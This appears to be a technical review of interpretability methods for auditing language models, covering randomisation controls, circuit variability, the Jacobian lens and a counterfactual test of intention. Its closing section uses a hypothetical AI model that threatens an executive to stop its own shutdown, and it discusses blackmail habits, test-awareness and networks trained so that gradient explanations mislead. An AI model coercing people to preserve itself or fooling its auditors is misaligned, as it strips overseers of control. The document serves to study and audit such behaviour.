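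They also showed that randomising the upper layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. Suppose a neuron receives equal numbers of large and small activations, all with random weights, and the large ones are ten times the size of the small ones. If the large ones make a positive total contribution, the total from the small ones exceeds it only about 3% of the time. A faithful explanation should therefore still highlight many of the same places. Skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged, preserve even more of the behaviour. When they randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, its logits still correlated strongly with the original ones, and the explanation barely changed.

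The residual stream of a transformer is a skip connection, so randomising one layer of a language model may have little effect. An analyst should check that the model's output has changed before expecting the attribution to change. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to establish whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

The choice of similarity measure can reverse a test's result. For example, two maps with scores (1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, yet they rank the four places in exactly opposite order. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar case in an image model that produces its own explanations. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, but the top tenth of places in the two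 maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that when the last three layers of a classifier were random, maps from a method named SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder's objections. For an audit, the best measure is the one that most directly tests the claim. If the claim rests on the ten highest-scoring components, the analyst should report how many of them remain in the top ten after randomisation.

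A method that used the weights only to generate random numbers would pass these tests, though its output would be useless, so even a clear pass proves little. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

### Random language models as a comparison

Recent work on language models has applied this control mainly to probes and sparse autoencoders. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper proposes a statistical test that would catch the same kind of error in interpretability:

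1. Choose a number that measures the finding, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Compute it for the real model.
3. Make B copies of the model with random weights, repeat the whole analysis on each, and count the copies that score at least as high.
4. Add 1 to the count and divide by B + 1, which gives the p-value.

Suppose an auditor finds that words marking a prompt as a test receive 40% of the total attribution. If none of 20 copies of the model with random weights reaches 40%, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one copy does, the p-value is 2/21, or 0.095.

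Probes on BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. This is probably because words such as "awful" reveal the answer, and enough of that information survives the random layers. For parts of speech, probes on the trained model beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. For geography, linear probes on Pythia-160M's word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of places. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers increased it slightly.

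Replacing all the weights with random ones gives an easy comparison, because the resulting model can't perform any task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests milder controls, such as randomising one block, shuffling the labels, rotating the residual stream at one layer or using a partly trained checkpoint. A partly trained checkpoint can show whether a signal was present before the model learned the behaviour under study.

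For attribution methods, the paper suggests measuring how well the scores correlate with the effects of real interventions. I would expect trouble here.

Janiak and colleagues found that untrained models respond almost linearly to changes in their activations, so a gradient may predict the effects of those changes better in an untrained model than in a trained one. The share of attribution on the words named in the claim is a safer measure for comparing the two.

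Sparse autoencoders need the same control, because audits such as Dupre la Tour and Mossing's score the directions an autoencoder finds. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes training autoencoders on Pythia models with their original weights and with random ones. A language model described each sampled direction, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted where the directions were active. The scores for random models were closer to those for trained models than to those for the control. A readable label is therefore poor evidence that the model learned the concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder itself at random values. In probes that used five directions at a time, these versions scored only 3% to 8% below fully trained ones.

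### Repeating the analysis

An attribution averaged over 500 prompts is an estimate that would change somewhat with a different 500. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much this affects circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They drew 100 new samples from each dataset with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and repeated the full circuit search on each sample. They also reworded prompts, changed the contrasting prompts and varied settings such as whether to average scores by mean or median.

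They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43.

The circuits varied substantially under nearly all these changes. Part of the variation comes from the model, because even the exact effect of patching one connection differed a lot between prompts. Estimating the effects with gradients added more variation, and the cut-off score for including a connection turned small differences in score into different circuits.

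An auditor can use the same procedure to report how stable a finding is. If one attention head is among the top 20 in 97 of 100 resamples and another in only 55, a report should not present them as equally well established. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses a version that takes less compute, repeating its circuit search in protein models five times with new data each time. However, repetition detects only errors that vary between runs, so if saturation hides a component from the gradient on every prompt, the component will be missing from all 100 rankings.

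Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced some of the variation to the scoring formula. EAP-IG multiplies a component's total change in activation by its average gradient as the input moves from one prompt to the other. This can misstate the component's contribution when its activation moves very little while its gradient is large. Suppose the gradient is 4 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, and the activation rises by 0.1 in the first half and 0.9 in the second. EAP-IG gives 1 × 2 = 2. Multiplying step by step gives 4 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.4, which is the real contribution if the component's effect adds to those of the other components. Their method, CEAP, uses the step-by-step product. Its circuits from different samples of 1,000 sentences overlapped with one another at least as much as those of EAP-IG did.

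A better formula didn't remove the effect of wording. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence in a grammar task, the sentence templates fell into two groups in GPT-2 Small, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. This is a good reason for auditors to test several phrasings and limit their claims to those.

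They consider a third kind of variation mostly harmless. A circuit's error on a single prompt is often expressed as a fraction of the model's own change in output, so it can become huge when that change is small. If the model's output changes by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.45, the error is 10%. If the changes are 0.01 and 0.06, the error is 500%, although the gap is 0.05 both times.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

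Averaging over prompts can also merge mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for addition and for remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 92% on addition and −17% on boxes, and the box circuit had 12% on addition. They then mixed the two datasets equally and searched for a single circuit. It reached 92% on addition and 70% on boxes, but these high scores did not reveal that it contained two mechanisms. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits.

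This can also happen within one task. They compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one circuit did, and in 7 pairs, neither did. To address this, they group prompts with similar attribution patterns before averaging, then test whether each group's circuit works on the other groups. This might help when studying a set of refusals, since a model could refuse some prompts because of their topic and others because they look like tests.

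Circuits that look different can still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task, using common words in some prompts and rare ones in others. They extracted 75 circuits with a method based on real patching. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but the connections specific to one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

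The two results are compatible because both rely on testing a circuit on prompts that were not used to derive it. Overlap between circuits is a much weaker guide to whether they transfer. In the study by Rai and colleagues, the median Jaccard index was only slightly lower for pairs in which neither circuit transferred (0.45) than for pairs in which both did (0.54). Testing a circuit also requires removing everything outside it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the common practice of keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

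Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for the name task in GPT-2, then looked for alternatives by searching again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share only 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Each is sufficient for the task, and removing either one makes the model perform slightly worse than guessing between the two names. An analyst who found only one of them could have seen it pass both tests and concluded that it was the mechanism. Chen and colleagues found these circuits by training a mask rather than using attribution scores, but the same ambiguity applies to a gradient method that returns one circuit.

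In a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, components A and B both copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. Either component alone reproduces every output. But if we turn A off in the full model, the output stays on because of B, while an explanation that includes only A predicts that it will go off. Turning off each component in turn therefore rules out both one-component explanations.

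### Planting a known cause

None of these controls shows that an attribution is correct, because nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary model. Researchers can create a known answer by building a model that relies on a cue they chose, as Bastings and colleagues did with inserted words. In 2023, Casper and colleagues did this with image classifiers that had learned to respond to a planted trigger, such as a small patch. They compared the maps from 16 attribution methods with the trigger's true location and measured the average difference per pixel. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but only an occlusion method, which covers parts of the image and measures the actual change in output, consistently beat a blank map.

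A blank map is harder to beat than it sounds, because the trigger covers so few pixels. If the trigger covers 100 of 10,000 pixels, a blank map is wrong by 1 on those 100, an average error of 0.01. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a score of 0.02 has an average error of about 0.02, twice as large, even though the trigger is easy to see in it. The result is better evidence that the maps contain a lot of background noise than that they fail to show the trigger.

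Knowing what to look for also makes the task easier. In a 2022 study of classifiers trained on spurious cues, Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations were little help to people who didn't know the cue in advance, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. An auditor looking for an unknown problem doesn't know the cue in advance either.

A trained network may also pick up some cue other than the planted one, and then a correct attribution looks wrong. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, avoided this by setting the weights by hand. They built 14 networks that read a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. Each network detects one chemical pattern, and the networks made no errors on millions of test molecules. They then counted the networks for which an attribution method was perfect, meaning that in every tested molecule containing the pattern, the method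 ranked every atom of the pattern above every other atom.

Each network had two alternative output stages. For a single match of strength s, one outputs s and the other outputs s capped at 1. At s = 2, both detect the pattern, but the slope is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

| Method | Perfect without the limit, out of 14 | Perfect with the limit, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
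| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 11 |
| Shapley value sampling | 2 | 2 |

The limit causes saturation, which makes the two simple methods perform much worse but improves integrated gradients. Without the limit, atoms outside the pattern can raise the output further even though they don't affect the decision, so part of the poor result comes from the choice of output score.

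Integrated gradients still made mistakes with the limit in place, including on about 15% of molecules for one pattern. The cause is the path from the baseline. Suppose the output is the smaller of 1 and a(2 + b), where a and b can each be 0 or 1. At those values b never matters, because the output is 0 when a is 0 and 1 when a is 1. But when a and b rise together from 0 to 1, b affects the output until the output reaches 1, so b gets a credit of 0.09 and a gets 0.91. Matuszek and colleagues found an atom that received credit this way and outranked some atoms in the pattern. They warn that hand-set networks show that a failure can occur, but not how often it occurs in trained ones.

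Planted causes can also help check a negative result. Before concluding that copying common and rare words uses the same mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained six small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. Their procedure detected this difference, so it could have detected a large enough difference in the copying task. An auditor who reports that no component responds to signs that the model is being tested needs a similar check, ideally on a language model with a planted secret.

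A gradient method's success at finding a planted cause is weaker evidence that it will work on a model someone has tampered with, because people can train a network so that its gradient explanations mislead while its outputs hardly change.

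## The Jacobian lens, which averages gradients over many texts

The Jacobian lens turns an activation from the middle of a language model into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, at that point in the text or later. Unlike the methods described so far, it doesn't need an output score M, so an auditor can use it without knowing which behaviour to explain. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

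The ranking comes from gradients averaged over texts unrelated to the prompt under study. If "fake" tops the list, the activation would usually push the model towards saying "fake", but it may not have had that effect on this prompt.

### Building the lens

An activation at one position can affect the last layer at the same position and at every later one. Each pair of a source position t and a target position t′ therefore has its own Jacobian from the middle layer to the last. The lens for layer ℓ is the average of these tables:

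$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{texts}}\;\sum_{t \le t'} D_\ell(t, t').$$

Here D_ℓ(t, t′) is the Jacobian for one pair of positions in one text, and N is the number of pairs in all the texts together. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to the text that models see in training. Each text has 128 × 129 / 2 = 8,256 pairs of positions, so the average covers about 8.3 million Jacobians. Summing before differentiating avoids computing them one by one:

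1. Run the model on a text and save its activations.
2. Take one number in the last layer's residual stream, add up its values at all positions, and backpropagate from the sum. One backward pass gives the rates for every position and every layer.
3. Average the rates over source positions. This gives one row of the matrix for each layer.
4. Do the same for every other number in the last layer, then average the matrices over the texts.

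For GPT-2 Small, this would take 768 backward passes per text. Afterwards the matrix stays fixed, and reading an activation takes one multiplication before the model's usual final steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, W_U is the matrix that turns the last layer into logits, and norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector first.

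Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and W_U takes the logit of "spider" from the first and the logit of "legs" from the second. Let the activation be (1, 3) and let

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying gives (1 + 6, 3) = (7, 3), so "spider" ranks first. Applying W_U directly to the activation would have ranked "legs" first, by 3 to 1.

Each word therefore has its own direction in the middle layer. For "spider" it is (1, 2), since 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the direction for a word w as

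$$d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^{\top}\,\Gamma^{\top} u_w,$$

where u_w is the word's row of W_U and Γ contains the fixed scaling factors of the final normalisation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that this is also the steepest direction for raising the word's score on average across contexts, because the average of many slopes is the slope of the average.

The method is fairly robust to changes in how the lens is computed. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the final block sometimes added noise to the word lists. Holding attention weights constant during backpropagation gave similar lists. Averaging over only ten texts was enough for the lens to beat the two older lenses described below.

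### From a word list to the J-space

Related words have similar directions, which makes the list repetitive. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) for "spider", (0.8, 0.6) for "web" and (0, 1) for "Rome", and the activation is (2, 0). The scores are then 2, 1.6 and 0. "Web" scores highly even though the "spider" direction alone accounts for the whole activation.

To list which word directions are active, Gurnee and colleagues look for a small set of them whose weighted sum, with no negative weights, comes close to the activation. In the example, the result is twice the "spider" direction and nothing else. The J-space is the set of all vectors that can be built this way from at most k word directions, where k is usually no more than 25. Without this limit, the sum could reconstruct nearly any activation, because a vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has dimensions.

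(The J-space isn't a space in the usual mathematical sense. If two vectors each need 25 different words, their sum may need 50, which puts it outside.)

The choice of 25 has some support. Gurnee and colleagues kept adding word directions until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would, which typically happened at around 25 in the middle layers. Those directions never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained.

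That small part has a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a J-space part and a remainder, then swapped one part at a time for the corresponding part of another item. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

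Swapping one word's direction for another can also change a model's reasoning. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. In a wider set of such tests, a swap of ordinary strength produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. So the directions do affect the model's answers, but swapping a word that appears in the list doesn't guarantee a different answer.

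### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, an older and simpler method, applies the final normalisation and W_U directly to a middle layer's activation. This is equivalent to using the Jacobian lens with the identity matrix. It assumes that all layers store information in the same format, which is reasonable near the output, where few layers remain to change the activation, but less so in earlier layers.

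*J-Space* compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gives possible next words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24, before words for body parts replace it.

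The tuned lens also uses a matrix for each layer, plus a constant, but training fits them so that the result matches the model's own final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps. On a prompt where the model had to work out "Mars" before answering "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the model. In the early layers its matrix had almost no effect, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant, which is the same for every activation.

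Gurnee and colleagues then tested all three lenses on six sets of prompts where the model has to compute a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Of the three, the Jacobian lens ranked the hidden word highest on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two. It was also the worst at predicting the model's next token. They consider this an advantage, since they want the intermediate steps and not the answer. These tests measure how often the lens shows a concept that is known to be there, but not how often it shows one that isn't, which an auditor also needs to know.

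In a review of the work, Nanda suggests that a gradient might do better here than a fitted predictor because it stays closer to what the activation contains now. A predictor learns whatever usually goes with a concept by the last layer, including results that later layers haven't computed yet. A gradient measures the effect of making the concept very slightly stronger, and such a small change doesn't set off any new processing.

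Suppose the strength of "spider" in an activation, a, is 0 in half the texts and 2 in the other half. The final score of "spider" equals a, and a later layer adds 3 to the score of "eight" when a is above 1. A straight line fitted to the texts gives "eight" a slope of 3/2 = 1.5 and "spider" a slope of 1, so "eight" ranks first. But the score of "eight" doesn't change with a near 0 or 2, so its gradient is zero in every text and the lens shows only "spider".

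This is the same saturation that makes attribution patching miss real causes. The Jacobian lens is useful for reading an intermediate step, but it doesn't show that the activation is about to produce "eight".

The contrast depends on how activations are distributed. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem by Charles Stein to show that if activations are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the average Jacobian is exactly the slope of the best linear fit. Suppose *a* has a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A few texts now fall on the steep part of the switch, and the average includes their huge slopes. Both methods then give "eight" a slope of about 1.2 and rank it above "spider".

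Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Nanda's explanation could therefore still be right, but comparing the Jacobian lens with the tuned lens doesn't test it in isolation, because the tuned lens targets only the next token while the Jacobian lens also includes effects on later positions.

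### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

An average of Jacobians may not resemble any of the individual Jacobians. If the Jacobian in one context rotates a vector 90 degrees to the left and the Jacobian in another rotates it 90 degrees to the right, each preserves the vector's length, but their average maps it to zero. Ostrow and colleagues found clear differences between average and individual Jacobians in four open language models, so they asked which directions remain after averaging.

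They describe a direction v by three numbers. The first, a, is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the last layer, over all contexts and later positions. It is large if the push grows from layer to layer and persists through the text. The second, ρ_τ, is the fraction of that effect left after averaging over later positions within each context. The third, ρ_c, is the fraction of the remainder left after averaging over contexts as well. The strength of v in the lens is their product:

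$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The equation holds by definition, because each fraction's denominator cancels against the term before it. It is useful because it separates two ways a direction can matter to the model and still be weak in the lens.

A direction that represents sarcasm might raise the logit of "bad" by 2 per unit in texts that praise something, and lower it by 2 per unit in texts that complain, where sarcasm reverses the meaning. If half the texts are of each kind, the average effect is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. The first row of the table shows this case, assuming the direction affects only this logit, and the other rows show variations.

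| Effect on the logit of "bad" | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Strength in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 2 in half the contexts, down 2 in the other half | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Up 2 in three quarters of contexts, down 2 in the rest | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Up 1 in every context | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Up 2 at one position, down 2 at the next, in every context | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching the direction on any single prompt in the first row would show the full effect. The lens gives zero, and adding more texts wouldn't help because the cancellation isn't noise. If the direction also made the model slightly more likely to say "sarcastic" in every context, the lens could detect the direction through that word, but it still wouldn't show how sarcasm affects "bad".

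The theory concerns directions in general, not only those the lens assigns to words. Ostrow and colleagues show that a word's direction is a mixture of the strongest directions in the average Jacobian. Each is weighted in proportion to its strength and to how closely its effect on the last layer lines up with the word.

The paper tests the theory on two-layer transformers trained to predict the next token in sequences generated from three hidden states that changed independently. In some sequences the states differed in how long they lasted, which changes *a*. In others they cycled at different speeds, which changes ρ_τ. The lens ranked the states in the predicted order in nearly every training run.

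To test ρ_c, they sometimes showed a two-valued state inverted, and a key in the preceding token indicated when. If the state is inverted half the time, its effects should cancel out, as in the first row of the table. The ranking again matched the prediction, but the measured ρ_c for this state was well above zero. One possible reason is that the transformer undoes the inversion early and then handles the state the same way in every context. The theory therefore predicts the ranking better than the sizes, and it has been tested only on toy models.

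This explanation does fit some of Anthropic's results. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits. The topic stays the same from word to word, and "orange" appears in the lens. Grammatical information changes with every word, so much of it should cancel. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants of the lens that weight later positions in a repeating pattern. Weights that alternate between +1 and −1 would recover the last row of the table at its full strength of 2.

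The theory also explains how the J-space can matter while accounting for so little of the variance. Variance measures how much activations vary along a direction, while a, ρ_τ and ρ_c measure the effect of pushing activations along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens favours can account for almost any share of the variance.

### A few pairs of positions dominate

The average covers millions of pairs of positions, but the pairs don't contribute equally. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair in Qwen3-8B and found that a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total, and that this imbalance grows in later layers.

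The large gradients form two patterns. In the first, which Yan and colleagues call short horizons, the source and target are the same position or close together, so the activation mostly affects the next few tokens. In the second, called sparse concepts, one position influences many later ones or is influenced by many earlier ones. A word at the top of the list may therefore be a concept the model is using, or just a word it's about to write.

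Yan and colleagues rebuilt the lens from selected pairs, using 200 texts each time, and tested it on tasks with known intermediate concepts. They counted the combinations of layer and position where a concept appeared in the top ten words. They also counted how many consecutive layers, going back from the end of the model, already ranked the correct next token first.

| Pairs used to build the lens | Places where the concept appears | Layers with the correct next token |
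|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 | 1.00 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| All except same position | 15.0 | 0.63 |

Dropping the weakest 80% of pairs helped, which suggests they add mostly noise. Attempts to separate the two patterns failed. Leaving out same-position pairs was expected to favour concepts over next tokens, but it made both results worse. Using only same-position pairs kept most of the concepts, so on this model the effects on later positions contribute less than the lens's design might suggest.

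I would be cautious about adopting the filter for audits on this evidence. Showing a concept in more places is an improvement only if the lens doesn't also show unrelated words in more places, and the study didn't count the unrelated words.

### Exact reconstruction with a detached Jacobian

The Jacobian lens uses the same matrix for every prompt, which makes it less accurate on any one of them. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computes a separate matrix for each input token in each prompt. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding up the results reproduces the model's output vector almost exactly. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic.

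Like RelP, the method holds attention weights, normalisation factors and the gates inside activation functions constant at the values they had on the prompt. With these parts fixed, the output is linear in the input, and Golden calls the matrix of its derivatives a detached Jacobian. An ordinary Jacobian also measures how these parts change with the input, and multiplying it by the input gives a result far from the output.

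This can make the detached version look like the more accurate of the two. But reproducing an output and predicting a change are different tasks. Take M(a) = a × a at a = 3 and freeze the first factor at 3. The frozen function is 3a, which gives the correct output of 9, while gradient times input gives 6 × 3 = 18. Now change a:

| New value of a | Frozen version predicts | Ordinary gradient predicts | Real change |
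|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| 1 | −6 | −12 | −8 |
| 0 | −9 | −18 | −9 |

For the small change, the frozen version is off by half and the gradient is nearly right. At 1, neither is accurate. The frozen version is exact at 0 only because both functions are zero there.

With several inputs, many different matrices reproduce the same output. If two inputs are both 1 and the output is 2, the coefficients (1, 1), (2, 0) and (100, −98) all fit perfectly, but they imply different things about how much each input matters. Golden's choice of what to freeze determines one set of coefficients, but the tiny reconstruction error doesn't show that this set is the right one for a causal question.

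Golden says that the detached Jacobian holds only at the exact input and becomes very different a short distance away, but argues that this matters less for language models, since real inputs are whole tokens and nobody needs to explore the space between them. That is fair for describing a computation that has already happened, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know what the model would have done if a sentence were removed from the input, because removing it changes the attention weights and gates that the method froze.

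Some evidence suggests that the matrices capture meaningful content. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "highway". When Golden computed a matrix from "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into Qwen 3 8B's activations on "Here is a painting of the", the model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. But these were pilot experiments, with one example for each of three models.

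### What the lens cannot name

Gurnee and colleagues list several limits of their lens. The most basic is that it has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can name only concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", which someone has to connect. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", which could mean many things.

The Jacobian lens has two extensions, the template lens and the oracle lens. The template lens covers a fixed list of about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude writes passages that stop just before the word would come, and the word's direction is based on how the average activation at that point differs from the average for other words. The template lens finds "blackmail" directly and still performs well on concepts of up to four tokens, where the Jacobian lens does much worse. But like the tuned lens, it is a fitted predictor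 and sometimes skips to the answer. The oracle lens uses extra trained models to produce whole phrases, such as "personal leverage over him", but needs much more compute.

The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related. A list with "user", "model" and "deceive" would look the same whether the model was working out that the user was deceiving it or that it should deceive the user, even though these are opposite findings for a safety audit.

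Some lists make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise from the averaging, pieces of concepts with no one-word name, or real content that people fail to recognise. They also haven't measured how common these lists are. An auditor who reports only the readable lists should say how many they left out, because some lists in a large enough set will look meaningful by chance.

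The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and become predictions of the next token in the last few. The early noise could mean that the model hasn't yet formed concepts that can be expressed in words, or that it has and the lens can't detect them. Yan and colleagues found that the average Jacobian fits the model's real computation worse the further a layer is from the output, which suggests the second explanation.

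In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in varying proportions. Without using the lens, they measured how close the resulting activation was to each country's. In early layers it moved smoothly from one to the other, but from about 38% of the way through the model it jumped, a pattern much like the activation plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found. The lens starts to give readable words at about the same depth. So something in the model itself changes there, but early layers could still hold information about the countries in a form that the lens misses.

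## Judging a signal that looks like a hidden intention

Suppose an auditor applies the Jacobian lens to a transcript and it ranks "leverage" or "fake" near the top of its word list, although the model never wrote either word. The list shows only which words the activation would usually push the model to say. To conclude that the model meant to coerce or deceive someone, the auditor also needs a definition of intention and a way to test whether the model meets it.

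### A counterfactual account of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention by what an agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed. Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, because she would stop if they were certain to grow without her. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew that the car would burn.

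In symbols, an agent following policy π intended the outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as under } \pi\big],$$

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. U is how much the agent values the result, and 𝔼 is the average over what might happen. The requirement about smaller sets keeps out side effects such as the car.

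Suppose an AI assistant assigns a value of 10 to staying switched on and −3 to sending a threat. An executive plans to shut it down, and only a threat would stop him.

| Situation | Value of threatening | Value of a polite reply |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 7 | 0 |
| The shutdown is off, whatever the assistant does | 7 | 10 |
| The executive gets upset, whatever the assistant does | 7 | 0 |
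| The threat cannot stop the shutdown | −3 | 0 |

If the shutdown is cancelled anyway, the polite reply becomes better than the threat, so the assistant intended to prevent the shutdown. If the executive is certain to get upset anyway, the choice of reply doesn't change, so upsetting him was a side effect. In the companion test in the last row, the threat no longer prevents the shutdown, so the assistant has no reason to make it.

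Nobody can look up these values in a real model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, it told the user to get emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues count this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. The two versions agree for an agent that makes the best choice however circumstances change, and that switches only when it gains by switching. Language models fit this description only roughly.

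One of their own examples shows how the behavioural test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user about explosives. But the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating, or made it favour caution over helpfulness. An auditor who adds a note cancelling a shutdown has the same problem if the note also makes the scenario look more like a test.

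### Why a gradient does not test this

The counterfactual test changes a fact about the situation and compares the model's decisions with and without that change, whereas a gradient measures how one decision's score responds to a tiny change inside the network while the situation stays the same.

Let L be the strength of "leverage" in an activation, and let u be 1 if a threat would achieve something and 0 if it would not. M is the logit of threatening minus the logit of declining. One model plans, with M = 4Lu − 2. Another has only learned that stories with an affair and a shutdown tend to end in blackmail, with M = 4L − 2. For L = 1:

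| | M when a threat would work | Gradient for L when a threat would work | M when the shutdown is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Model with a habit | 2 | 4 | 2 |

On the original prompt, the two models have the same score and the same gradient for "leverage". They differ only after the shutdown is called off, when the planning model stops making threats and the other model keeps making them.

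The gradient for u would distinguish the two models, since it is 4 for the planning model and 0 for the other. But the analyst would first have to find the direction that represents whether a threat would work. The change from "works" to "doesn't work" is also large, and an activation plateau could make the planning model's gradient close to zero too. Rewriting the prompt avoids both difficulties.

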